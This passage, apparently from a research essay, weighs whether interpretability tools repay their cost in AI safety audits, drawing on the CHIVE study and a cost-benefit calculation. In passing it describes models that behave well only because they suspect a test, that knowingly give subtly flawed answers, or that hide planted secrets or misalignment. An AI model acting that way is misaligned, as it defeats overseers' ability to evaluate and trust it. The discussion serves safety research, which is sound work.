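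They also argue from the field's record. The AI Frontiers article lists methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In 2023, for instance, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders to scale down mechanistic interpretability and to plan as if it will fail.

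Some interpretability researchers share part of this concern. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Google DeepMind moved effort away from SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

More direct evidence comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It presents CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary answers and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function really returns 2 to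 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a test of interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read another model's transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also make up to five queries to a tool that read the other model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). None of the three tools improved its predictions.

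The result held for two target models, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings and found none that helped. The tools sometimes gave the predictor a useful clue and sometimes misled it. They nearly always described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could usually see both in the transcript. They almost never described the connection between the two. The NLA's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

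The same kinds of tools have done well in tests on planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the tools can find information there that is missing from the prompt. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, a tool may output that word even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, which reveals the secret. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so nothing in the tool's output stands out. If they are right, success rates on model organisms overstate how well the tools work on real models, and the estimate of $c$ for a frontier model should be lower.

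### What supporters can answer

In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum post about the paper, co-author Samuel Marks called the result a negative update on the tools, but he did not think it tested the strongest case for interpretability. In CHIVE, anyone can find the right answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. Interpretability should help most where this is impossible. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm, such as killing someone, only because it silently suspects a test, and it is hard to write a scenario realistic enough to check. Or a model might knowingly give an answer with a flaw too subtle for people to notice.

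This is a good reason not to conclude from CHIVE that the tools are useless. But in the cases Marks describes, nobody can easily check the tools' results, so researchers would have to trust them where there is least evidence that they work. CHIVE also tested only tools that read activations. It excluded steering because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict.

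Another defence is that the tools suggest explanations, which researchers then check in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four of the published cases, including this one, and found that Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that agents with NLAs were better at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, but this fault had again been planted.

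The best reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that an audit can succeed without a full explanation of the model. Lindsey's team understood very little of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they subtracted one direction and showed that a misalignment rate of 0% was misleading. Google DeepMind cites this as an example of partial but useful understanding, and adds that SAEs did no better than the simple direction. Hendrycks and Hiscott might agree, because they recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing circuits. Their objection applies much more to expensive attempts to explain a whole model than to cheap attempts to look inside one.

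### The sums with a lower chance of success

If studies' chance of catching a problem falls by the same factor for every model, the order of the models does not change. Suppose the chances fall to a tenth, to 2% for the frontier model and 6% for the small one. The values per unit of cost fall to 0.02 and 0.0075, but the small model still comes first only if $t$ exceeds 0.125.

The order can change if the chance falls more for frontier models, as CHIVE's explanation of the planted cases would suggest. If it falls from 20% to 5% for the frontier model and stays at 60% for the small one, the value is 0.05 for the frontier model and 0.075 for the small one. The small model is then the better choice even without transfer, although neither study achieves much because so little harm is at stake.

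A lower chance of success also makes other uses of the money more attractive. Barez and colleagues advise funders to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add, compared with spending the same amount on something else. Suppose that better behavioural safeguards prevent 0.05 units of harm per unit of cost. With the chances at a tenth of their original values, a direct study of the frontier model is not worth funding. A study of the small model would be worth it only if

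$$0.0075 + 0.1t > 0.05$$

which requires $t$ to be above 0.425. Someone who doubts both that studies catch much and that findings transfer should therefore spend the money on safeguards.

Funders should also count only what interpretability adds to cheaper methods. Suppose that prompting the frontier model and reading its answers costs 1 unit and catches a problem 15% of the time, and that spending the other 9 units on its internals raises this to 20%. The behavioural part is worth 1.5 per unit of cost, while the interpretability part is worth

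$$\frac{100 \times 0.10 \times 0.05}{9} \approx 0.056$$

That is barely more than the safeguards. If interpretability added nothing, as in CHIVE, it would be worth zero however dangerous the model was.

Behavioural tests should come first for every model that matters. They are cheap. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about $1–2, and less than a tenth of that with an open model as the investigator. The interpretability budget should then go to questions these tests cannot answer, such as whether a frontier model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.
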